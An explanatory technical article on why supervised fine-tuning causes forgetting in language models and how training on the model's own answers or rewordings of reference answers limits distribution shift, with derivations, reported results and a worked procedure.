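# Fine-tuning a language model on its own answers, or on its own rewording of reference answers, to limit distribution shift

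## What fine-tuning on reference answers does to a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on questions paired with answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. Developers use it to fit a general-purpose model to a particular job, such as calling software functions or solving word problems in a set format. The training usually improves the model at that job but often damages unrelated abilities. One remedy is to replace as many of the supplied answers as possible with text the model wrote itself, either its own answer to the question, if correct, or a rewording of the supplied answer that keeps its meaning.

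The starting model is the model before this fine-tuning. It is also called the base, seed or backbone model, and it has usually already been trained to follow instructions. The reference answer is the answer that comes with the data set, written by a person or by another model. It is often called the gold answer.

### Probabilities and the training loss

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens so far. In the textbook's example, a model with the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes new probabilities for the next position. In the example, "the" has a probability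 of 0.77 after "all".

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" comes to 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products over hundreds of tokens become vanishingly small, and researchers therefore add logarithms instead. The log probability of "all" is −0.82, that of "the" after it is −0.26, and the two tokens together have −1.08. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more the model expected the text. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable parameters,

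$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ so as to make the reference answers more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the summed negative log probability of all $N$ reference answers in the training set, which is how Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, write it:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

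Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss; the question serves as context. At each position the model receives the reference answer up to that point, even if it would have written something else, and training raises the probability of the next reference token. The probabilities at a position sum to one, so the other tokens together lose the probability that this one gains. The loss treats tokens that carry the substance of an answer the same as tokens that reflect somebody's habits of phrasing. It also doesn't reward a different answer that is equally correct. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, identify this one-sidedness as one source of the damage.

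Sums of log probabilities do not allow a fair comparison between a short text and a long one. Perplexity does, because it averages over tokens before undoing the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

For "all the" the average is −0.54 and the perplexity is 1.72. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 10 would mean that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexities are hard to compare exactly between models that split text into tokens differently, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook.

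Perplexity describes how one model rates one text. To compare two models, or one model before and after training, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 at some position, and after fine-tuning gives each 0.5. With the tuned model as $P$, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With the starting model as $P$, it is 0.37 nats. The result depends on which model is $P$, and papers on fine-tuning do not all make the same choice. For whole answers, there are too many possibilities to sum over, so researchers usually estimate the divergence by sampling answers from $P$ and averaging the difference between their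 log probabilities under the two models.

### Two correct answers, far apart in probability

Most questions have more than one good answer, and a model may assign those answers very different probabilities. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. The task is to write a function that adds two lists using Python's "map" and "lambda". The reference answer stores the added values in a variable and returns that variable as a list. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with about seven billion parameters, wrote a function that does the same in one line and calls its inputs "list1" and "list2" instead of "nums1" and "nums2". The two functions return identical results, but the model gives the reference answer a log probability of −84.32 and its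 own answer −36.64. If these are natural logarithms, the model considers its own answer about 5 × 10²⁰ times as probable as the reference.

That ratio partly reflects length, because every additional token lowers the summed log probability and the reference function is the longer of the two. The paper gives no token counts, so the figures can't be converted into perplexities. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because in an example from the group's 2024 paper, the shorter answer is the less probable one. The question is whether a driver in New York needs insurance to register a car. The reference answer has twelve words and a log probability of −109.9, while the model's own answer has twenty-four words and a log probability of −2.4. Per word, that is about −9 for the reference answer and −0.1 for the model's.

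The other, larger reason to discount the difference in log probability is that a model's own output is probable by construction. Gupta and colleagues generated the 2025 paper's answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and ordinary sampling also favours probable tokens. Almost anything a model writes, right or wrong, will therefore score higher than almost anything somebody else wrote. The list-adding case is interesting because the probable answer is also correct. The 2025 paper's wider comparison accounts for this by plotting log probabilities for 84 MBPP exercises on which the model's own answer and its rewording of the reference were both acceptable. The reference answers still tend to be further from what the model would write. This is a small, selected sample, but in those cases the training could have used a much less surprising text without giving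 up correctness.

### Forgetting, and how to measure it

Forgetting, often called "catastrophic forgetting", happens when fine-tuning makes a model worse at tasks other than the one it is being trained on. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures it as a drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks, which for its language models covered common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. This is the usual approach, but it can hide much of the forgetting, because a model that loses ten questions it used to answer correctly and gains ten others keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore compares results question by question. It counts a change from right before training to wrong afterward as forgetting, and the reverse as "backward transfer".

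For somebody fine-tuning a model, two numbers matter most. Task gain is the relative change in score on the trained task. Retention is the average relative change on $K$ other tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. With $a$ for the score on the trained task and $b_k$ for the score on other task $k$,

$$\text{task gain} = \frac{a^{\text{after}} - a^{\text{before}}}{a^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{b_k^{\text{after}} - b_k^{\text{before}}}{b_k^{\text{before}}}.$$

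The definitions come from Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They call the second one BWT, for "backward transfer", a phrase Harmon uses with a different meaning.

In an early example, *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of training the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat on reference answers from OpenFunctions, a data set for calling software functions. The model's score on that task rose from 19.6 to 34.8, a task gain of 78 percent. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 29.4 to 21.5, although the training data contained no school mathematics. Its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 13.4 to 9.8. Both scores fell by about 27 percent, so retention is −27 percent.

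Relative changes exaggerate small differences when the starting score is low. The 27 percent relative drop on HumanEval, for example, means the model solved six fewer of the 164 problems. Averaging across tasks can also hide a loss on one behind an improvement on another, so Khan and colleagues use a forgetting score that counts every improvement as zero.

### Two gaps that papers run together

Explanations of forgetting often cite a "gap", "shift" or "drift" between distributions, but these words refer to two different things. The data gap is the mismatch between the training answers and the starting model's distribution, and it can be measured before training as the perplexity of the answers under that model. Distribution shift is the change that training causes in the model's own distribution, usually measured as the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. Yang and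 colleagues attribute forgetting to the "distribution gap" between the task data and the model, but use "distribution shift" both for the change in the model and for a property of the rewritten answers.

Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the reference answers while moving it further from the base model. Khan and colleagues call the current model's distance from the reference answers policy-label divergence, and its distance from the base model KL-to-base. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the competition mathematics set MATH. Over 5,000 steps, the model moved away from the base model and its loss on the training answers fell from 1.85 to 0.04, meaning it could predict them almost perfectly. Accuracy on MATH rose from 48.1 to 62.4 percent, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, fell from 66.9 to 45.2 percent.

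In Khan and colleagues' results, most of this forgetting happened before the loss on held-out reference answers, the usual check on training, began to rise. When that loss reached its lowest point, at step 1,000, about two thirds of the eventual drop in ARC-Challenge accuracy had already happened, leaving it at 52.3 percent. This only partly fits their explanation, which attributes much of the forgetting to the later phase when the loss rises.

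The evidence that distribution shift predicts forgetting is good but not uniform. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence between starting and tuned models on the newly trained task and plotted forgetting against it. A single curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across training methods in a toy experiment with a small image classifier, and 71 percent in their language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one of its two data sets, but the correlation was often negative on the other, the biomedical set BioASQ. Each of those correlations rests on six training runs, which are too few to overturn the earlier result but enough to count against treating KL divergence as a substitute for testing the model.

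Khan and colleagues prove a bound, of limited use, on how much fine-tuning can change a model's scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, the expected score on a task cannot change by more than the average of $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ over that task's questions, with the tuned model as $P$ and the starting model as $Q$. A divergence of 0.02 nats thus allows a change of at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which is already the largest change possible, and a 200-token answer reaches 0.5 nats at just 0.0025 nats per token. Bounding the change on another task also requires the divergence on that task's questions, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the trained task. The theorem therefore does not explain why a shift on mathematics problems should predict a loss on a science quiz.

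### The job

The problem starts with a model and a set of questions, each with a reference answer. The goal is to produce one training target per question so that fine-tuning on the targets teaches the model the task while changing its other behavior as little as possible. To do this, the targets are made closer to what the model would write itself, since training on text to which the model already assigns high probability is expected to change it less.

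There are three kinds of target. An own answer is one that the starting model samples when shown only the question. A reworded answer is one that it writes when shown the question and the reference answer together. The third kind is the reference answer itself. Wu and colleagues measured all three with the open model Llama 3 8B Instruct, keeping only own answers that were correct:

| Mean perplexity | MBPP (programming) | MATH (mathematics) |
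|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 4.83 | 2.45 |
| Reworded answer | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| Own answer | 1.16 | 1.34 |

Rewording closed most of the gap on the programming exercises but little of it on the mathematics. Low perplexity is not enough to make a text a suitable training target, because a model assigns about the same probability to its wrong answers as to its right ones. Each generated answer must therefore pass an equivalence check, which tests whether it can replace the reference answer. If none passes, the model is trained on the reference answer itself.

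## Why a model's own answers change it less

Part of the reason is mathematical and holds for any language model, but the argument applies only to the start of training and to an idealised way of sampling. Evidence for the rest has to come from experiments, and some of their results conflict.

### Unfiltered samples

Suppose a model answers a question many times and a developer then fine-tunes it on all of the answers, right and wrong alike. On average, the first training step changes nothing. Training moves the parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the log probability of the training text rises fastest. Averaged over answers that the model itself samples, the gradient is

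$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Because the probabilities always add up to one, raising some lowers others, and over the model's own samples the two effects cancel.

The updates from a model's own answers also cancel token by token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. According to *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), the loss pushes each logit in proportion to the gap between the target's probability for that token and the model's. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. A sampled "yes" pushes the logit of "yes"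 up by 0.1, and a sampled "no" pushes it down by 0.9. Since the model samples "yes" nine times as often, the pushes balance on average.

Training on a reference answer has no such balance. If the reference token is "no" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the first pass through the data pushes "no" up by 0.9 and "yes" down by 0.9, and no other sample offsets this. The push on a reference token is always one minus its probability, so it is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.001. Most of the pressure to change therefore comes from the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

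The balance also depends on sampling at the model's actual probabilities, which developers often don't do. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens. At that temperature, "yes" would come up 96 percent of the time instead of 90, so training on the samples would make the model more certain even without filtering. Wu and colleagues then kept the correct answer with the lowest perplexity, which adds to the effect.

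### What the check adds

If unfiltered samples teach nothing on average, whatever a model learns from its own answers must come from the equivalence check. Let $p_0$ be the starting model, $S$ the set of answers that pass the check, and $a$ the pass rate, the total probability of $S$ under $p_0$. Discarding every answer outside $S$ leaves samples from the starting distribution conditioned on acceptance:

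$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{a} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad q(y \mid x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Repeating the calculation above with $q$ in place of the full distribution gives an average gradient, at the starting point, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{a}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y \in S} p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log a.$$

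On average, the first training step therefore moves the model towards a higher pass rate. The samples don't favour one accepted answer over another any more than the model already did.

The distance to this target is easy to work out, because $q$ is $1/a$ times as large as $p_0$ for every accepted answer. Its KL divergence from the starting model is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y \mid x)\ln\frac{1}{a} = -\ln a.$$

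A pass rate of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.69 nats, and a pass rate of 0.05 gives 3.0 nats. If the model always passes, the distance is zero and there is nothing to learn.

No other distribution that gives only accepted answers lies closer to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this by splitting the divergence of any such distribution $r$ into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, q) - \ln a.$$

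The first part is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ equals $q$. Suppose a model has two right answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and two wrong ones, with 0.4 and 0.1. The pass rate is 0.5, and filtering gives the right answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, at a distance of 0.69 nats. If a model always gives the same answer, its distance is the negative log of that answer's original probability. Always giving the first right answer would be as accurate as the filtered distribution but 1.20 nats away, and always giving the second would be 1.61 nats away. A model that learned to write only the reference answer to the list-adding exercise would be 84 nats from where it started.

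The distance for a whole training set is the average of the distances for its questions, and the hard questions dominate it. For example, nine questions with a pass rate of 0.9 and one with a pass rate of 0.05 give an average of 0.39 nats, and the hard question accounts for three quarters of that. A question that the model never answers correctly has no filtered distribution.

### Where the derivation stops

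The result concerns the whole filtered distribution, but a developer usually stores one accepted answer per question and trains on it for several epochs, or passes through the data. If the model ended up giving only the stored answer, its average distance from the start would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\ln p_0(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) - \ln a,$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the accepted answers, a measure of how varied they are. In the four-answer example this comes to 1.37 nats instead of 0.69. Long answers make the difference much larger. Memorising the model's own function for adding two lists would cost 37 nats. That is less than half the cost of the reference answer but far above the minimum for any reasonable pass rate. Models don't usually memorise every training answer, but each additional epoch moves them in that direction.

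The gradient is also zero only on average and only at the start of training. Any actual batch of samples differs a little from the model's distribution, so training on it changes the model slightly. The stored answers then come from an earlier version of the model, and the mismatch grows as training continues. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports in its post *On-Policy Distillation* that fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The company attributes the loss to this growing mismatch.

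Sampling and filtering new answers after each round of training would keep them current. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this cycle leads to the closest fully accurate distribution that the model can represent, but the proof assumes a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack.

The derivation does not cover reworded answers, because the reference answer is in the prompt when the model writes them but not when it trains on them. They come from a different conditional distribution, $p_0(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})$, and their average gradient is not zero even without filtering. The model learns from the change of prompt, and the resulting target is not guaranteed to be the closest possible one. The arithmetic also limits only how far the model must move on the training questions, and does not show whether a small move there does little damage on other tasks.

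### Varying the share of reworded answers

Yang and colleagues tested the link between training text and forgetting by varying the share of reworded answers in the training data from zero, which is ordinary fine-tuning, to one. To see how far each tuned model had changed, they compared its responses with the starting model's on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measured the overlap in wording, and a third score compared numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. They also measured the distance between the two models' parameters.

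As the share of reworded answers rose, the fine-tuned model's responses became more similar to the starting model's, its parameters moved less, and its scores on the other benchmarks improved. Adding training examples had the opposite effect on all three measures.

This shows that the effect grows with the dose, which a single comparison could not show. But it doesn't identify the cause, since reworded answers may also be more uniform or more clearly written than the originals. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because safety on AdvBench was one of the benchmarks. When a model stops refusing harmful requests, the same responses lower its safety score and make it less similar to a starting model that refused them.

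### Leaving out the improbable tokens

Wu and colleagues designed a more direct test. If a model's own answers protect it because they have low perplexity, removing the high-perplexity tokens from the reference answers should protect it too, even if no generated text is used.

They ran the starting model once over each reference answer and excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability, so this excluded tokens with a probability below 0.4, about 20 to 24 percent of the total. The model still read the excluded tokens when predicting later ones. This could work because, according to Xie and colleagues' analysis, giving a token no weight in the loss is equivalent to making the model's current distribution the target at that position, so the loss there contributes no gradient.

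The main comparison used two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained them with LoRA, a technique that adjusts small added matrices instead of all of a model's parameters. The retention figures cover four other tasks, among them GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and BIRD, a test of writing database queries. Each cell gives task gain and then retention, in percent:

| Training text | Gemma, MBPP | Gemma, MATH | Llama, MBPP | Llama, MATH |
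|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −21.8 / −38.2 | −22.8 / −36.7 | −2.2 / −34.7 | −17.8 / −14.1 |
| Reworded answers | −4.7 / −3.2 | −28.8 / −14.1 | −9.6 / −5.3 | 4.8 / −1.1 |
| Own answers | 5.7 / −8.1 | 9.1 / −1.7 | 1.6 / 3.1 | 9.6 / 0.3 |
| Masked reference answers | 0.0 / 0.4 | 7.8 / −2.9 | 3.2 / −0.2 | 6.4 / −0.3 |

Masking preserved about as much ability as training on the model's own answers did. Llama solved only 213 of the 374 MBPP training exercises, so its own-answer set left out many of the hardest ones. That omission does not explain why the set caused little forgetting, because the masked set covered all 374 exercises and still caused almost none.

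For Llama, the choice of which tokens to mask matters a great deal. Masking a random quarter of the tokens in the MBPP answers left retention at −40.4 percent, and masking the quarter with the lowest perplexity left it at −33.0 percent. The choice matters less for Gemma. Random masking improved its retention from −38.2 to −8.6 percent, so training on fewer tokens was enough to prevent most of the loss.

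A small share of tokens can cause most of the damage. For Gemma trained on MBPP, masking only the tokens with a perplexity above 1,000, about 6 percent of the total, brought retention to −2.9 percent. On MATH, the same threshold masked 2.5 percent of tokens, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge still fell from 74.7 percent before training to 25.4 percent afterward. Lowering the threshold to 25 masked 9.3 percent of tokens and raised accuracy after training to 72.9 percent.

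The comparison's weaknesses are mostly in its baseline. Training on reference answers made both models worse at the task they were being trained on, which suggests the settings were too aggressive. When Wu and colleagues cut Llama's learning rate, the size of each training step, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, retention on MBPP improved from −34.7 to −1.6 percent and task gain rose from −2.2 to 1.3 percent. Masking still did better at the lower rate, with retention of 1.4 percent and a task gain of 2.2 percent, but only slightly. Much of the forgetting in the table therefore comes from combining improbable text with large steps.

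Some of the drop in scores may also come from a change in answer format rather than lost ability. After training on MATH reference answers, Mistral 7B Instruct's GSM8K score fell from 31.7 percent to zero, although its MATH score barely changed. The GSM8K scoring script looks for a number after a particular marker, so the model had most likely stopped writing its answers in that format.

Mistral is also an exception to the pattern. Calculated from its raw scores, its retention after training on MBPP was about 5 percent with reference answers and −1 percent with its own answers, mainly because training on its own answers lowered its GSM8K score by nearly 29 percent.

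### Smaller updates, or different ones

Low-perplexity text produces a small loss and therefore small gradients, so training on it could protect a model simply by changing its parameters very little. Wu and colleagues measured the size of the LoRA update after training on MBPP. The results for Llama fit this explanation, with an update size of 17.75 for reference answers, 7.31 for reworded answers, 6.53 for the model's own answers and 0.55 for masked reference answers.

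Gemma's update was about the same size with reference answers (5.69) as with reworded answers (5.78), but retention was −38.2 percent with reference answers and −3.2 percent with reworded ones.

Forcing the update to be small doesn't reproduce the benefit of masking either. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on unmasked reference answers with weight decay and dropout, standard techniques against overfitting, until the updates were about as small as with masking. The run with the smallest update of the three, 0.54, had a retention of −11.2 percent, while the masked run, at 0.55, had 1.9 percent. (The masked run's retention is −0.2 percent in the main comparison, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

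Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their small image classifier. Various measures of parameter change accounted for 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, and changes in the network's internal activations accounted for 52 to 55 percent. KL divergence accounted for 96 percent with the starting model as $P$ and 93 percent with the tuned model as $P$. The derivation above uses the tuned model as $P$. With the starting model as $P$, the divergence is infinite if that model ever gives a wrong answer, because the filtered distribution assigns wrong answers a probability of zero. Trained networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, but the theory still uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting.

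The direction of an update seems to matter more than its size. In the same classifier, the training steps that caused the largest KL changes tended to point in the direction that harmed the old task most. Wu and colleagues found that reference answers spread Llama's update over more independent directions than low-perplexity text did. Neither finding explains why training on improbable tokens should lead to forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown.

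### Better answers, or more familiar ones

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) proposed that a model learns better from text in a style familiar to it, and measured familiarity by low perplexity before training. Answers written by language models also often contain more explanation than people's, which could make them better training material for any model, but the paper was an early argument that this is not the whole reason.

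To separate style from content, they had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answer a question and then paraphrase the answer, and they sorted the versions by perplexity under the model being trained. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on a thousand examples at a time from GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, and ECQA, which contains commonsense questions. The lower-perplexity version gave better results on the trained task in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 percentage points. For instance, Mistral scored 30.3 percent on algebra after training on answers with a mean perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1 percent after training on paraphrases with a mean perplexity of 4.66.

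In another experiment, GPT-4 corrected the target model's own answers with as few changes as possible. For Mistral, the corrected answers averaged 134 tokens, against 165 for GPT-4's own answers, and were probably less well reasoned. Mistral still learned about as much from them. It scored 31.4 percent on algebra, against 30.2 percent when trained on GPT-4's answers, and 56.2 percent on GSM8K, against 59.7 percent. Asking GPT-4 for more detailed steps usually made its answers less useful for training.

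Those experiments measured learning on the trained task. Ren and colleagues also have a less controlled comparison of forgetting. Mistral scored 41.3 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Training on human-written explanations from ECQA lowered this to 25.8 percent, while training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions raised it to 46.2 percent. GPT-4's answers must therefore have done more than avoid damage, and familiarity alone can't explain the gain.

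Uniformity is another possible advantage. Answers by many human writers vary in style much more than answers by a single model. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared human answers to general questions with GPT-3.5's rewordings of them and with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote unaided. All three sets were rated almost equally correct. Llama 3 8B won 1.9 percent of comparisons against GPT-4 after training on the human answers, 3.6 percent after training on the rewordings, and 5.7 percent after training on the unaided answers. The unaided answers were the most uniform in both style and perplexity.

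Uniformity did not make up for badly wrong answers. On programming questions, Llama 2 13B's unaided answers were rated 1.7 for correctness, against 3.7 for people's answers, and were no better than those as training text. The models that wrote answers in this study were all different from the model being trained, so the benefit of uniformity can't depend on a model being trained on its own text. But Li and colleagues did not measure forgetting, so uniformity remains untested as an explanation for differences in forgetting.

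Whether the answers are correct seems to have little effect on retention. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on only its wrong answers to MBPP, and its MBPP score fell from 59.3 to 56.1 percent. Training on correct answers raised the score to 60.6 percent. On the other tasks, the two versions scored nearly the same. Llama scored 80.2 percent on ARC-Challenge after training on wrong answers and 79.3 percent after training on correct ones, and the corresponding GSM8K scores were 77.0 and 77.3 percent. This agrees with the derivation. Keeping only the wrong answers gives a target at a distance of $-\ln(1-a)$, which is also small unless the model is nearly always right.

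### Stored samples and fresh ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that training on one set of a model's own correct answers does not protect the model indefinitely, so low perplexity under the starting model is not enough. They sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. They compared this with training on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps sampling new answers during training and the better-scoring ones become more probable.

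The three tasks were IFEval, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For the two smallest models, the paper gives both the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and the KL divergence with the starting model as $P$:

| Model and task | Own answers, sampled once | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
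| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Training on the model's own answers caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in three of the six cases. In both MMLU cases, it did so despite a smaller KL divergence, which counts against Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 over all the runs, but this pools tasks whose typical divergences differ by a factor of ten or more, which tends to hide any relation within each task. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least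 forgetting in every row.

Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the problem in Chen and colleagues' experiments with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU. Accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that from training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

Other features of reinforcement learning mattered less. Removing its explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less but forgot similarly little. Using a 3B Qwen model on chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out learning from wrong answers as the reason reinforcement learning forgets less. Continually sampling the model's answers and training only on the correct ones worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used another model's wrong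 answers as negative examples forgot roughly as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, to explain the advantage of fresh samples. Fitting the curve to outside samples of the new task drew probability away from the old hump. Training on the curve's own samples moved the new hump into place and left the old one largely intact, unless the new task lay very far away. With a single hump, outside samples instead caused slightly less forgetting. The simulation shows how fresh samples could have an advantage, but it doesn't cover training on correct answers that the model generated and saved beforehand.

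A difference in the amount of training may explain the conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that training Llama on its own stored answers caused almost no forgetting. Wu and colleagues had 213 solved exercises for MBPP, with one answer to each. Chen and colleagues had 10,000 to 13,000 questions per task, with up to five answers to each, and trained their two smallest models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, five times Wu and colleagues' standard setting. With a smaller learning rate, training on stored own answers caused less forgetting but reached lower accuracy on the trained task, even after ten epochs. This is consistent with the derivation, which suggests that the stored answers are harmless at the starting point and become more harmful as the model moves away from it. No experiment has yet varied the amount of training while holding everything else in the two studies constant.

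Sampling fresh answers during training is not strictly necessary, though. Shenfeld and colleagues trained an image classifier to label digits as even or odd, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. When they drew the training labels from the starting model's own distribution over correct labels, which is the filtered distribution $q$, ordinary supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the stored outputs of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance of learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers saved from their reinforcement learning runs, which caused only slightly more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. In each case the training data was fixed in advance, but it came from a distribution that solved the task while staying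 close to the starting model. A single stored answer per question represents that distribution poorly, and sampling again as the model changes is one way to compensate.

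## Building the training set in order of preference

For each question, the procedure tries the model's own answer, then the model's rewording of the reference answer, then the reference answer itself, and adds the first one that passes the equivalence check to the training set. It starts with the text to which the model is likely to assign the highest probability.

### The procedure

The developer starts with a model, a set of questions with reference answers, and an equivalence check, and chooses a number of samples, $k$. For each question:

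1. Show the starting model the question alone and sample $k$ answers.
2. Check each answer against the reference answer. If any pass, store one of them and go to the next question.
3. If none pass, show the model the question together with the reference answer, ask for an answer in its own words, and sample up to $k$ rewordings.
4. Check the rewordings in the same way. If any pass, store one of them and go to the next question.
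5. If no rewording passes either, store the reference answer.

Once every question has a target, the developer fine-tunes the starting model on the targets with the ordinary loss. The training prompt contains only the question, even when the target is a reworded reference answer, because the model will have no reference answer when it is in use. The model does not change while it generates the targets, so the developer can process all the questions in parallel.

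The prompt used to sample the model's own answers should match the training prompt, because the model also learns from any difference between the two. The same happens with reworded answers. In their 2025 experiments on GSM8K, Gupta and colleagues asked the model to think step by step at the end of the sampling prompt but left that line out of the training prompt, so the model also learned to write worked solutions without being asked.

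### Three invented questions

Suppose a developer is training a small model on word problems, samples one answer at each stage, and accepts it if its final number matches the reference.

In the first problem, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 30. The reference answer is "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66". The model writes, "The shop starts with 12 × 8 = 96 pencils. After selling 30, it has 66 left." Its final number matches the reference, so the developer stores the model's answer and doesn't ask it for a rewording.

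In the next problem, a coat costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, and the task is to find the original price. The model adds 20 percent to $80 and gets $96, which fails. The developer then shows it the reference answer, "80 / 0.8 = 100". The model rewords it as "The sale price is 80 percent of the original price, so the original price was 80 / 0.8 = $100." This version passes and becomes the target.

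The last problem is to count the ways five people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together, counting rotations as the same. The model treats the table as a row of chairs and gets 72. The reference answer is "4! − 2 × 3! = 12". When rewording this answer, the model misreads 3! as 3 and gets 18. Both attempts have failed, so the developer stores the reference answer.

### Variants and ancestors

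Published methods differ mainly in which of these steps they leave out. Selective Self-Rehearsal (SSR), which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out the rewording. If the model's own answer fails, SSR uses the reference answer, as it would for both the coat and the round table. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), from Yang and colleagues, skips the step of trying the model's own answer. It rewords every reference answer, including the one about pencils, and uses the original if the rewording fails. A different 2026 method is also called SDFT, so "rewriting SDFT" is a clearer name for this one.

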